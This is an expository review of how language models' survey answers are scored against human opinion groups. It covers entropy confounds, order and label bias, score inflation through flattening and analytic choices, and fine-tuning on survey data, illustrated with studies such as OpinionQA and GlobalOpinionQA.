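A uniform answer scores higher with groups whose opinions are more evenly split. On the World Values Survey, Liu and colleagues give it an alignment score of 0.863 with Mongolia, 0.800 with the United States and 0.750 with Myanmar. A model whose answers are close to uniform will therefore seem to agree most with evenly split groups, whatever their members believe, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of whose views the model has learned.

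### How a flat answer ranks groups

Let q be a group's answer distribution over K options and u the uniform answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the group to the uniform answer is

KL(q ‖ u) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / (1/K)) = log₂ K + Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The last sum is the negative of the group's entropy in bits, so the divergence equals log₂ K minus the group's entropy. Since log₂ K is the same for every group that answers the question, the groups' divergences differ only through their entropies. The same is true of averages over many questions if every group answered all of them. Ranking groups by their closeness to a uniform answer therefore ranks them by how divided they are, and the ranking contains no information about the model.

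For other distances the relation is close but not exact. The Wasserstein distance also depends on where answers fall on the scale. Suppose one group splits evenly between the first and second of four options, and another splits evenly between the first and last. Both have a normalised entropy of 0.5, but the uniform answer's alignment score is 0.67 with the first group and 0.83 with the second, whose answers balance around the middle of the scale. The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the other direction, from the uniform answer to the group, depends heavily on the options the group chooses least often.

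The pattern is different for concentrated answers. The table compares two invented groups on the question about confidence in the military. The divided group's answers are split (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), with a normalised entropy of 0.92, and the united group's are split (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), with a normalised entropy of 0.62.

| Model's answer | Alignment with divided group | Alignment with united group |
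|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Everything on the first option | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Everything on the last option | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A model that puts all its weight on one option fits a united group better than a divided one if it picks the united group's favourite, and worse if it picks the opposite end of the scale. Its ranking of groups therefore depends on which options it chooses. Such a model also tends to match people less well as they become more divided. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed to match a larger number of demographic groups on questions where human answers varied more. That result compares questions, not groups, but the pattern is the opposite of the one for flat answers, which match people better when they are more divided.

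### States, demographic groups and countries

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the entropy relation in real models by comparing each model's divergence from the 50 US states with the entropy of the states' answers to the 25 census questions. Every model appeared closer to the states with higher entropy, and the relation was roughly linear. It held both with the options in the census's order and for the adjusted responses, which were averaged over many orders, although averaging greatly changed how the models ranked against each other.

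On the original studies' own measures, models also seem to agree most with groups whose opinions are evenly split, both for the 60 US demographic groups in OpinionQA and for 60 national populations in GlobalOpinionQA. Before adjustment, three models did not follow this trend on OpinionQA: Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, which took the most computing power to pre-train. After adjustment, they followed it too.

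Option order may not have caused these exceptions, even though averaging over orders removed them. Averaging pulls a model's answers towards an even split even when the model has a real preference, and more even answers follow the entropy relation more closely. It may therefore have removed some of the three models' real preferences along with their order bias.

### A second reading of OpinionQA

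Santurkar and colleagues reported that all the base models they tested best matched the opinions of similar groups: people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. They suggested that this was because the models had learned from similar snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers. They also found that all the models matched some groups poorly, such as people over 65 and the widowed, and noted that almost none of the workers who supplied human feedback for OpenAI's InstructGPT were over 65.

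Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In the same polls, the groups whose answers are closest to uniform are people with low incomes (by income), moderates (by ideology), and Protestants and Catholics (by religion). The furthest from uniform are people over 65 (by age) and the widowed (by marital status). Within these categories, a model with uniform answers would therefore agree most with the first set of groups and least with the second, without having learned anything about any of them.

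Santurkar and colleagues found that their group rankings were robust to changes in the prompt and to a random order of options. For the base models, this robustness doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because a pattern that comes from the human data should persist under any prompt change that leaves the model's answers fairly evenly spread across the options.

Agreement between different models is weak evidence of a shared social bias for the same reason. Elle scored seven reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions by converting the rewards for each question's options into an answer distribution. The scores varied a lot between models, but the groups ranked in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.91 across income groups. People earning less than $30,000, Southerners and people with less formal education ranked high, and those with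 extreme ideologies ranked low. Elle interprets this as a shared social bias, arguing that if the models' preferences were independent, every group would have a similar average rank.

That reasoning fails because some groups are easier to match by chance. Suppose we draw a model's answer distribution at random, with every split across four options equally likely. The model's average alignment score would be 0.83 with a perfectly even group, 0.79 with the divided group in the table and 0.64 with the united one. Many such models would tend to rank the groups in the same order despite having nothing in common. The reward models may share a real bias, but Elle's main analysis has no uniform baseline, so the similar rankings don't establish one.

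### Does the liberal shift survive?

Santurkar and colleagues also reported that human-feedback training changed which groups OpenAI's models agreed with most, from moderates and people with low incomes to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this change could also be an artifact of order and label bias. They didn't test this directly because they left OpenAI's models out of their analysis of the opinion polls.

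The best available test is in the appendix to the original study. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options of each question once and used that order for every model. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci, survey order | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, survey order | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
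| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.692 | 0.674 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.698 | 0.673 |

The liberal shift remains after the answer options are shuffled. Text-davinci-003's score was 0.060 higher with liberals than with very conservative people when the options were in the survey's order, and 0.069 higher when they were shuffled. The gap also grew in two earlier feedback-trained models, from 0.018 to 0.044 in text-davinci-001 and from 0.033 to 0.055 in text-davinci-002.

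A preference for the letter A can't easily explain a gap of this size, because shuffling puts a liberal answer at A about as often as a conservative one. If the two groups' scores typically differed by 0.15 on a single question, in either direction at random, the average difference over 1,498 questions would be only about 0.004.

Entropy can't explain the ranking either. Moderates and people with low incomes are the most evenly split groups in their categories, so a model that spreads its answers evenly would fit them best, as davinci does. But text-davinci-003 fits liberals better than moderates, and of the five income groups, it fits the lowest worst.

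The model's concentrated answers might still exaggerate the shift if liberals are more united than conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues removed this possibility by sharpening each political group's answers on contentious topics until nearly all the probability was on the most common answer to each question, which made the groups almost equally united. Text-davinci-003 then closely matched the typical views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

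The shift varies by topic, though, and text-davinci-003 fits conservatives best on religion. The poor fit with older people is also less general than the original summary suggests. When the answers were in the survey's order, text-davinci-003 scored almost the same with people over 65 as with the youngest group, although a gap of 0.017 appeared after shuffling.

Santurkar and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to the entropy argument. The closest is a later benchmark by Meister and colleagues, including Tatsunori Hashimoto, who also worked on OpinionQA. They agree that first-token probabilities are a poor guide, but because these probabilities understate how well models can match human groups. Their benchmark includes a uniform baseline, but its leaderboard averages over groups, so it doesn't show which group differences come from entropy.

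### Mongolia in second place

Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B for verbalised distributions on World Values Survey questions, without naming a country, and ranked 66 countries and regions by their alignment with its answers. Mongolia came second, behind the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

The table shows the alignment scores of three models and of a uniform answer.

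| Answer | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

Mongolia's survey answers are nearly uniform, and OLMo's verbalised distributions are also flat, with an average normalised entropy of 0.87. Myanmar came last in OLMo's ranking, scoring 0.121 below Mongolia. A uniform answer produces a gap of 0.113 between the same two countries, so almost all of the difference comes from how evenly each country's respondents are split.

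Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's opinions are close to Mongolians'. But they also point out that verbalised distributions often don't match the model's own choices. When the prompt named no country, the verbalised distribution and the first-token probabilities had the same most likely option on only 56% to 68% of questions, depending on the model. A verbalised distribution may therefore score highly without matching the answers the model would give.

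Their remedy is to mix the two distributions:

mixture = w × first-token probabilities + (1 − w) × verbalised distribution,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. They want the mixture to keep the spread of the verbalised distribution while its most likely option matches the model's first-token choice. Take an example with first-token probabilities of (0.21, 0.65, 0.10, 0.04) and a verbalised distribution of (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10). The first favours option B and the second option A. With w at 0.2, the mixture is about (0.36, 0.41, 0.14, 0.09), which favours B but is still fairly spread out.

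They don't choose w separately for each question. For each model and dataset, they fit a single weight by minimising the sum of two terms:

1. The first term is the total variation distance between the mixture and the verbalised distribution, which is smallest when w is 0.
2. The second is a penalty whenever the first-token choice isn't the mixture's most likely option. It equals the lead of the top option over that choice, multiplied by a constant that sets how much agreement matters.

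They set the constant for each model by maximising the share of questions where the top options agree minus the total variation distance from the human answers. Across six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, agreement rose from 71.6% for the verbalised distributions to 95.6% for the mixtures, but the average distance from the human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture therefore represents the model's own choices better but people's answers worse. The method gives these two goals equal weight, and others could reasonably weight them differently.

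Liu and colleagues then averaged each model's weights over the three datasets and applied them to the country ranking. Mongolia fell in all six models, by an average of 11.3 places, from a mean rank of 14.0 to 25.3. It fell from 2nd to 10th in OLMo and from 15th to 39th in Llama 3.1 70B. Mexico fell by an average of 9.0 places and Thailand by 7.3, while the Netherlands rose by 15.2 and Germany by 12.2. The overall order changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 between the old and new rankings. The United States stayed in the top two for every model.

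Mongolia's fall does not by itself show that the new ranking is more accurate. The mixture is more concentrated than the verbalised distribution, and a more concentrated answer tends to lose the most agreement with evenly split populations, even if it contains no better information about them.

Liu and colleagues therefore checked the scores against BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge on topics such as food, work and celebrations. It covers 11 of the 66 countries, including the United States, China, Iran and Nigeria, but not Mongolia. For each model, they calculated the correlation between its accuracy on a country's questions and its alignment score with that country, using both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, for a total of 12 comparisons.

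The mixture had a higher correlation than the verbalised distribution in 10 of the 12 comparisons, all except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions. Of the three methods, the mixture had the highest correlation in seven comparisons, first-token probabilities in four and the verbalised distribution in one. Six of the mixture's seven were for the three open models that Liu and colleagues ran themselves. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixture was highest in only one of six comparisons, by 0.001.

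This is modest support for the method. Many of the differences are small, such as 0.634 against 0.621 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. With 11 countries, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.89. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 for the 10 wins out of 12, but the test treats the comparisons as independent even though they all use the same countries. Knowing a country's customs is also different from sharing its opinions, since a model could answer every question about Mongolian food correctly and still disagree with most Mongolians about religion.

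### Comparing groups fairly

Researchers can account for entropy directly by calculating the uniform answer's score with each group and comparing it with the model's score. This works better than adjusting for entropy because it uses the same distance measure as the alignment score, and so captures any effect of where answers lie on the scale. All groups must also have answered the same questions, which isn't guaranteed in GlobalOpinionQA. A few countries had answered fewer than five of the 100 questions that Meister and colleagues selected and Liu and colleagues reused.

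Most of Mongolia's lead over Myanmar disappears when models are scored by how much of the gap between a uniform answer's score and a perfect score of 1 they close. For Mongolia, that gap is 0.137, and Llama 3.1 70B closes about 9% of it. Llama also closes about 9% of the gap for Myanmar, which came last in its ranking of verbalised distributions, but it closes 53% for the United States. Qwen2.5 72B shows nearly the same pattern, with 12% for Mongolia, 13% for Myanmar and 53% for the United States. OLMo still does better with Mongolia than with Myanmar, at 18% against 7%, but closes 46% of the gap for the United States. The American lead is therefore a real difference that entropy doesn't explain.

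The sum of squared errors shows exactly how a group's internal agreement enters a distance:

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² = Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ,

where p is the model's answer and q the group's. The first term is the same for every group. The second is the chance that two randomly chosen members of the group give the same answer, so it counts against united groups whatever the model answers. Only the third depends on both sides. Apart from the factor of −2, it is the chance that one answer drawn from the model matches that of a random group member. For a uniform answer, this chance is 1/K with every group.

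A model can be closer to one group by distance but agree more often with members of another. Suppose a model answers (0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20) to the military question. Its alignment score is 0.92 with the divided group and 0.73 with the united one. But its answer matches that of a random member of the united group 31.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the divided group. The alignment score is higher for the divided group because the model reproduces that group's spread of opinion more closely, while the match rate shows which group's answers the model favours.

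After accounting for entropy, OpenAI's feedback-trained models also still lean liberal, and base models' answers in the emulation test by Grief-Albert and colleagues still reflect which groups differ most.

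## How can a score be raised without better knowledge of people?

An alignment score depends partly on how researchers process a model's answers, which questions they keep and which distance measure they use. Changing any of these can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing new about people. Nobody appears to have documented researchers doing this to make a model look better. The evidence of the risk is limited to worked examples, which prove that the methods work, and experiments, which show how far scores move when researchers change such settings for ordinary reasons.

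### Flattening an overconfident answer

The simplest method is to mix the model's answer with a uniform one. The table shows the effect of mixing 30% model with 70% uniform on the military question, where people split (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). The answers are invented for illustration.

| Model's answer | Shares | Total variation before | Total variation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, right ranking | 0.80, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
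| Sharp, reversed ranking | 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.335 |
| Flat, reversed ranking | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.215 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Mixing improves all three non-uniform answers, but only the first ends up better than uniform. That answer had the right ranking but too much confidence, so reducing the confidence calibrates it, using information the model already had. For the two reversed answers, mixing only makes the mistake smaller, and no mixture can get them below 0.20. Yet a researcher who compared only the scores before and after mixing would see the sharp reversed answer's alignment score rise from 0.42 to 0.71.

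Mixing can beat the uniform answer even if the full ranking is wrong. In this example, the model only has to give the first two options a combined probability of more than half, because people choose those options more often than a uniform answer predicts.

Raising the temperature also flattens an answer. It replaces each share pₖ with

pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 4, the sharp answer with the right ranking becomes about (0.41, 0.27, 0.19, 0.14), and its total variation distance falls to 0.04. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so it can't repair a wrong ranking either.

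The best temperature depends on how divided people are. If people had split (0.85, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01), the same temperature of 4 would have raised the sharp answer's distance from 0.05 to 0.44. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that a higher temperature also tends to pull the average answer on an ordered scale towards the middle, which can make predictions worse.

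### Fitting the temperature to the human answers

Meister and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the first-token probabilities of three models. For each dataset and each way of describing the group, they chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the human answers. The fit therefore used the same human answers that the model was scored against. The table shows the average total variation distance, over all three datasets and on GlobalOpinionQA alone.

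| Model | All datasets, before | All datasets, after | GlobalOpinionQA, before | GlobalOpinionQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.484 | 0.303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.442 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.455 | 0.491 |
| Uniform answer | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.486 | 0.486 |

GPT-4's error fell by 0.277. Replacing the model's answers with uniform ones would achieve about two-thirds of that reduction (0.187). Flattening alone can't produce the rest, so GPT-4's first-token probabilities did contain information about which options people prefer. Using the human answers to set the temperature matters less than it might seem, because one temperature for a whole dataset can't encode much about individual questions.

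Llama 3 70B's results are hard to explain. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so fitting the temperature should never make the error worse if 1 is an option, yet the error rose on GlobalOpinionQA. A very high temperature makes almost any answer uniform, so a wide enough search should also have reached about 0.363 over all datasets. Perhaps the search covered a narrow range, or minimised something other than the reported average.

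Fitting a separate temperature to each question is a much more serious problem. Suppose 70% of people choose one of two options on each question, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 to an option picked by coin flip. When the coin flip picks the majority's option, the researcher can choose a temperature that lowers 0.9 to 0.7, for an error of 0. When it picks the other option, a very high temperature gives an even split and an error of 0.20. The average error is 0.10, half that of the uniform answer, even though the model has no information about people's answers. With a single temperature for all questions, the same model's average error could not fall below 0.20.

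Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried both kinds of fit on OpinionQA with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 without scaling, 0.17 with one temperature for all questions and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. Jo points out that fitting a temperature to each question requires the human answers to every question, which nobody would have for a new survey.

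Even with that knowledge, temperature can't always do much. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to draw from probability distributions described to it. On 100 distributions of types it hadn't been trained to sample, using the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the error beyond sampling noise. Training the model to sample removed 36%. In a second experiment, they trained it on urn draws and on prompts that stated how people in various countries had answered opinion questions. This removed 61% to 72% of the error on an unfamiliar task about book preferences. But the prompts for that task also stated the right percentages, so the model got better at drawing from a known distribution, not at predicting what people think.

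### Averaging, dropping refusals and choosing questions

Because of convexity, averaging a model's answers over option orders or prompts can also raise the score. On the military question, a model that always picks the letter A has a total variation distance that averages 0.75 over the possible orders. If the researcher averages the answers before measuring the distance, the result is uniform and the distance is 0.20. The alignment score rises from 0.58 to 0.83, although the model's choices don't depend on what the options mean. The increase is therefore not evidence that averaging has uncovered a real opinion.

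Dropping refusals can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model declines to answer the military question with a probability of 0.90 and gives the four options probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. After the researcher drops the refusals and rescales the rest, the model matches people perfectly. If refusals counted as an answer and nobody in the survey refused, its total variation distance would be 0.90. Dropping whole questions can also raise a score. If a model scores 0.90 on the 60 questions it answers and would score 0.70 on the 40 it declines, leaving out those 40 raises its average from 0.82 to 0.90.

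*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that higher temperatures improved alignment but markedly increased the number of invalid answers. It used a temperature of 0.9, partly because alignment was better there and partly to limit invalid answers. The paper explains this openly, but it means that alignment scores influenced the choice of the temperature at which alignment was then measured.

The choice of questions changes both the model's score and the baseline score it is compared with. Meister and colleagues picked GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagree strongly, and many of these have one-sided answers within a country. In Pakistan, for example, 95% of respondents called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable. GPT-4's unscaled first-token probabilities scored about as well as a uniform answer on these questions, but far worse than a uniform answer over all three datasets. A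 model with nearly uniform answers would score better on questions or populations with evenly split answers, as Mongolia's high ranking showed.

### Choosing a method after seeing the results

Researchers can also try several ways of getting answers from a model and report the highest score. In the study by Liu and colleagues, switching from first-token probabilities to verbalised distributions raised Qwen2.5 72B's average alignment score from 0.765 to 0.875, although the model's most likely answers hardly got closer to people's.

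Choosing a different distance measure can also raise a score. In the earlier emulation test, the base models almost always beat the uniform answer when scored by Wasserstein distance, but only about half the time when scored by total variation, so the same answers could support a strong or a weak claim.

Cummins (2025) measured the combined effect of such choices in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. He simulated 85 participants from a psychology dataset using 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, personal details in the prompt, and way of presenting the questions. Combinations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did poorly on another, such as matching the distribution of their scores. He then repeated part of a study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between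 the relationships in the simulated data and those in the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Picking the highest-scoring of those set-ups inflates the result even when all of them are equally good. If 66 scores differed only by independent random error, the highest would on average be about 2.4 standard errors above their shared true value. Some set-ups may really be better than others, so picking a good one isn't necessarily a mistake. Cummins doesn't accuse anyone of exploiting this choice, and a researcher could inflate a score this way without noticing.

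### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data, is the most powerful way to raise a score. It can teach a model what people think, but it can also teach the model to spread its answers more evenly or to copy the way pollsters arrange their options. Telling these effects apart requires a uniform baseline, questions that were not in the training data, and a test with reordered options.

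In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) meet the first two conditions. They trained models to match the answers of 22 US groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other Pew polls and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows average Wasserstein distances.

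| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform answer | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

All three fine-tuned models clearly beat the uniform answer on both surveys. Resampling the real respondents gives a distance of 0.031 on OpinionQA, and Llama 3 70B closed about 57% of the gap between the uniform answer and that limit. About two-thirds of the chat model's large improvement on OpinionQA only brought it level with the uniform answer. Suh and colleagues attribute its poor score before fine-tuning to the high probability it put on a single letter, such as A.

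The same baseline helps interpret Jo's results, which don't include one. On a similar set of questions, adjusting a single temperature gave a score of 0.17, about what a uniform answer would get. Jo's fine-tuned model scored 0.13 on new questions, so it probably learned more than how to spread its answers evenly.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model used the group named in the prompt. They compared its answers for one education level with the real answers of people at other levels. The fine-tuned model's error grew with the distance between the two levels, as it does between real groups, even though only two of the six levels were in the training data. The untuned model did not show this pattern. Flattening couldn't produce it, so it is good evidence of knowledge about groups. Suh and colleagues don't appear to have tested reordered options, so some of the improvement could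 still come from learned patterns, such as predicting that few people will choose the last option.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reordered the options. They trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on new countries, new questions or both. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B, calculated as 1 minus their Jensen-Shannon measure, so higher is better.

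| Version of Llama 3 8B | Familiar questions, new countries | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.775 | 0.759 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 0.868 | 0.775 |
| Instruct | 0.654 | 0.586 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.886 | 0.781 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned, wrong country in prompt | 0.830 | 0.757 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned, options shuffled | 0.818 | 0.758 |

On new questions, fine-tuning raised the Instruct model's score by 0.195, to about the level the base model had before any fine-tuning. The base model gained only 0.015. Most of the Instruct model's gain therefore probably came from correcting its overconcentrated answers. It also kept 88% of that gain when the prompt named the wrong country. Cao and colleagues conclude that option order isn't a major concern, because the drop from shuffling the options is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning. But on new questions, that drop brought the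 fine-tuned model back to the level of the untuned base model. The results on familiar questions are stronger, since the fine-tuned model still did better than either untuned version after shuffling.

The study has no clear uniform baseline. In one comparison, a "uniform random distribution" scores only 0.35 to 0.37 on new questions. Giving every answer option an equal share would score that low only if people were nearly unanimous on most questions, so the baseline probably used random shares.

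In these two studies, training a model directly on the distance used in the score did not produce a better score than training on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Cao and colleagues got an average score of 0.823 by training on the Kullback-Leibler divergence and 0.771 by training on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, on which the score was based. Suh and colleagues found that training on the Wasserstein distance produced about the same Wasserstein distance as training on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but a worse Kullback-Leibler divergence.

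A poor starting score can also make fine-tuning look better than it is. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on interviews and surveys, shuffling the options and labels to prevent position bias. When the models predicted whether groups had positive, neutral or negative attitudes, their Wasserstein distances fell from 1.5–1.7 before fine-tuning to 0.30–0.46 after it. But the original models did about as well (0.30–0.45) when the prompt contained a few examples. If neighbouring attitudes are one step apart, a uniform answer can't be further than 1 from any group, so it would also have beaten the original models without examples. Fine-tuning did help more than examples in predicting individuals' attitudes, with an accuracy of 55–57% compared with 40–45%.

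A better average can also hide new errors. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on World Values Survey answers from the five personas it matched worst. Its misalignment fell by 16.8%, and it matched all five personas better. The worst-matched personas were American before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards.

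## How can order and label bias be removed from the answers?

Averaging a model's answer over every order of the options, which gives the adjusted response, removes order and label bias. A question with K options requires K! prompts, so four options require 24, five require 120 and ten require more than 3.6 million.

Cyclic rotation needs only K prompts for a question with K options. The first option moves to the end of the list each time, so every option takes every place and letter exactly once. The method assumes that only an option's own place and letter matter, because most options keep the same neighbours. This assumption seems safe for tests with right answers. Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried other sets of orders that pair each option once with each letter and got similar results.

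Bias can be measured by how much a model's accuracy depends on the letter of the right answer. Llama 30B, for example, scored 68.2% on MMLU when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters averaged 13.2 points for 20 models. Rotating the options through the letters and combining the five answers to each question lowered it to 2.0 points and raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 65.0%. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from combining answers, which can help even an unbiased model.

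Researchers who sample answers instead of reading probabilities can randomise the option order for each sample without drawing more samples. Other features of the prompt matter too. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that varied five features of the prompt, each in two ways. GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they averaged over all 32 versions.

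### Scales that have an order

Rotation and shuffling suit questions such as which party someone supports, but not questions whose answers form a scale. A rotated version of the military question would list "A fair amount", "Not too much", "None at all", "A great deal". Surveys rarely use such an order, and the people whose answers are used for comparison saw the scale in order. The model's answers to the rotated version may therefore partly reflect the unusual order.

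Reversing an answer scale keeps its options in a natural order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did this for half of its 500 samples per question and mapped the reversed answers back to the original scale. Using only one direction isn't enough, because the order can change which group scores higher. OpinionGPT, one of the models in the study, has a separately trained version for each of several groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the version for men averaged 0.55 with the original order and 0.30 with the reversed one, while the version for conservatives averaged 0.45 and 0.32.

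Reversing the options removes only part of the bias, however. It cancels a preference for one end of the list over the other, but not a preference for the ends or for the middle. On a four-option scale, reversal swaps the first option with the last and the second with the third, so the end options never take a middle place. If a model always picks A, averaging over both directions puts half its answers on each end of the scale, and it looks deeply divided. If it always picks B, its answers are split between the two middle options, and it looks moderate. Both averages have an alignment score of 0.77 with the people in the military example, compared with 0.83 for the uniform answer that full shuffling would produce.

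### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

Cheaper methods estimate how much a model favours each letter and then correct answers that it gave in a single order. Three of them use nearly the same formula:

corrected log p(i) = log p(i) − m(i),

where p(i) is the probability of letter i and m(i) is the average log-probability of that letter over a set of calibration prompts. The researcher converts the results back to probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The methods differ mainly in their calibration prompts, and for opinion questions that difference is crucial.

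PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses rotated versions of the same questions. It assumes that

p(i) = prior(i) × content(i) / Z,

where prior(i) is the model's preference for the letter, content(i) is its preference for the option that carries the letter, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The prior covers position bias as well as label bias, because an ordinary list always ties letters to places. The procedure has four steps:

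1. Ask a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in all K rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Every option has carried every letter once, so the content terms add the same amount to each letter, and any remaining difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Convert these averages into a prior for each question, and average the priors over the questions.
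4. Ask the remaining questions once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

Suppose the prior is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and a model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20 on a new question. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.14 and 0.67, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37, so most of the apparent preference for A came from the letter.

With five options, PriDe uses an average of 1.2 prompts per question, compared with five for rotation. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the standard deviation across letters from 13.2 to 6.3 points and raised accuracy to 58.8%, but it removed much less bias than full rotation did. It also leaves confident answers confident, whereas averaging probabilities makes them less confident.

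If PriDe's assumption holds, averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities over all K rotations recovers the content term exactly, as averaging log-odds did with two options. This is harder with commercial models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't return probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. A letter that never appears in the sample then has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

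PriDe doesn't work fully on ordered scales because it needs rotations of the answer options. With only the original and reversed orders, the content terms no longer cancel. Researchers can estimate the model's bias toward A over D, or B over C, but they can't distinguish a bias toward the letters A and D from a real preference for extreme answers.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average over the test questions themselves, so their method needs no extra prompts. They designed it for classification tasks such as judging sentiment. They found that calibrating instead on an input with no content, such as "N/A", can introduce a bias of its own. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence answers another and both are "N/A", the match may bias the model towards "yes".

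Batch calibration assumes that a model without bias would favour each label about equally over the batch. That is reasonable if the right answers are spread evenly, but it can erase a real opinion. Suppose "Agree" is always option A, and a model with no label bias gives it a probability of 0.80 on each of ten statements. The average log-probability of A then equals its log-probability on every statement, so the correction turns all ten answers into even splits.

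In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) guard against this by calibrating on about 100 questions whose correct answers are spread equally over the labels. They tested 12 open models, and on Llama 3.1 8B they compared RBCorr with batch calibration and with calibration on inputs with no content, such as "N/A". The table shows the base version's accuracy on three tests and the percentage-point change from each correction.

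| Test | Options | Accuracy before | "N/A" calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | 2 | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3 | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 4 | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The large accuracy gain on bAbI came where the bias was largest. Bias here is the total variation distance between the distribution of labels the model chose and an even split. RBCorr reduced it from 0.410 to 0.009 on bAbI. On the four-option test, bias fell from 0.146 to 0.038 but accuracy barely improved, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers.

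A correction estimated in one setting is also unreliable in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats. Zheng and colleagues had found that PriDe's priors transferred fairly well between academic subjects, but they used similar tests and set no such threshold. For a survey, it seems safest to re-estimate the correction for every model and prompt.

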